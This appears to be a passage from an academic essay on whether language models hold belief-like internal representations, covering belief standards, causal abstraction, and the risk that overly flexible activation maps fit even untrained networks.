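Kiefer's account needs states that can be true or false, but a state can influence an output without being either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it to produce its output. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

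Psychologists can measure people's confidence by paying them according to their forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the model's internal states, which researchers can access far more easily than those of people. By their standards, the idle probe is highly accurate but fails on use, because the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

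Accuracy matters less for inference than for belief. "Dallas is in California" is false, but the model still drew the appropriate conclusion from it. A system whose premises were nearly all false could still infer well, although an observer would struggle to work out what its states meant.

A researcher who also applies Kiefer's marks can avoid counting coherence twice by relying on accuracy, uniformity and use to establish the beliefs.

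### Maps that fit anything

Researchers need a map from premises to activations before they can replace a premise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such maps. An algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses this approach to study how a model tracks what characters in a story believe, by copying activations between contexts and comparing the results with those of an explicit algorithm.

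Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the map between them can be as complicated as we like. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that later layers can produce every possible output.

A network with random weights has learned no geography, but a complicated map could still label its activations for "Dallas" as "Texas" and its activations for "Oakland" as "California". To carry out the swap, someone could find a pattern of activations that happens to make the network output "Sacramento" and have the map label it "Dallas, but in California". The network would pass the test for fit, but only because the map contained the geography. This is the same triviality objection as in the example of water in a gutter.

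Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using language models with random weights. The task was like completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough map, their interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which are limited to weighted sums. That restriction makes an assumption about how networks store information, and it can produce false negatives. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the coin-toss process perfectly, although the beliefs don't appear in it in linear form. But Sutter and colleagues found that models needed simpler maps as training went on. A simple map that works is therefore better evidence than a complicated one, although nobody has a principled way to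 weigh accuracy against complexity.

Researchers can also apply the same map-making method to an untrained network for comparison, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) does with a transformer. If the method finds premises there too, finding them in a trained network is little evidence that the network learned them. Another safeguard is to fit the map on some contents and test it on others, since a map that only stores the right answers will fail on new contents.

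Swapping activations can give misleading results if it pushes them to values they never normally take, because the network may then respond through connections it doesn't otherwise use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk in a test on Llama-2-7B by copying values from real inputs. The tree experiment is even more secure because Brinkmann and colleagues copied part of a layer's output directly from one tree to another and didn't need to fit a map for the swap.
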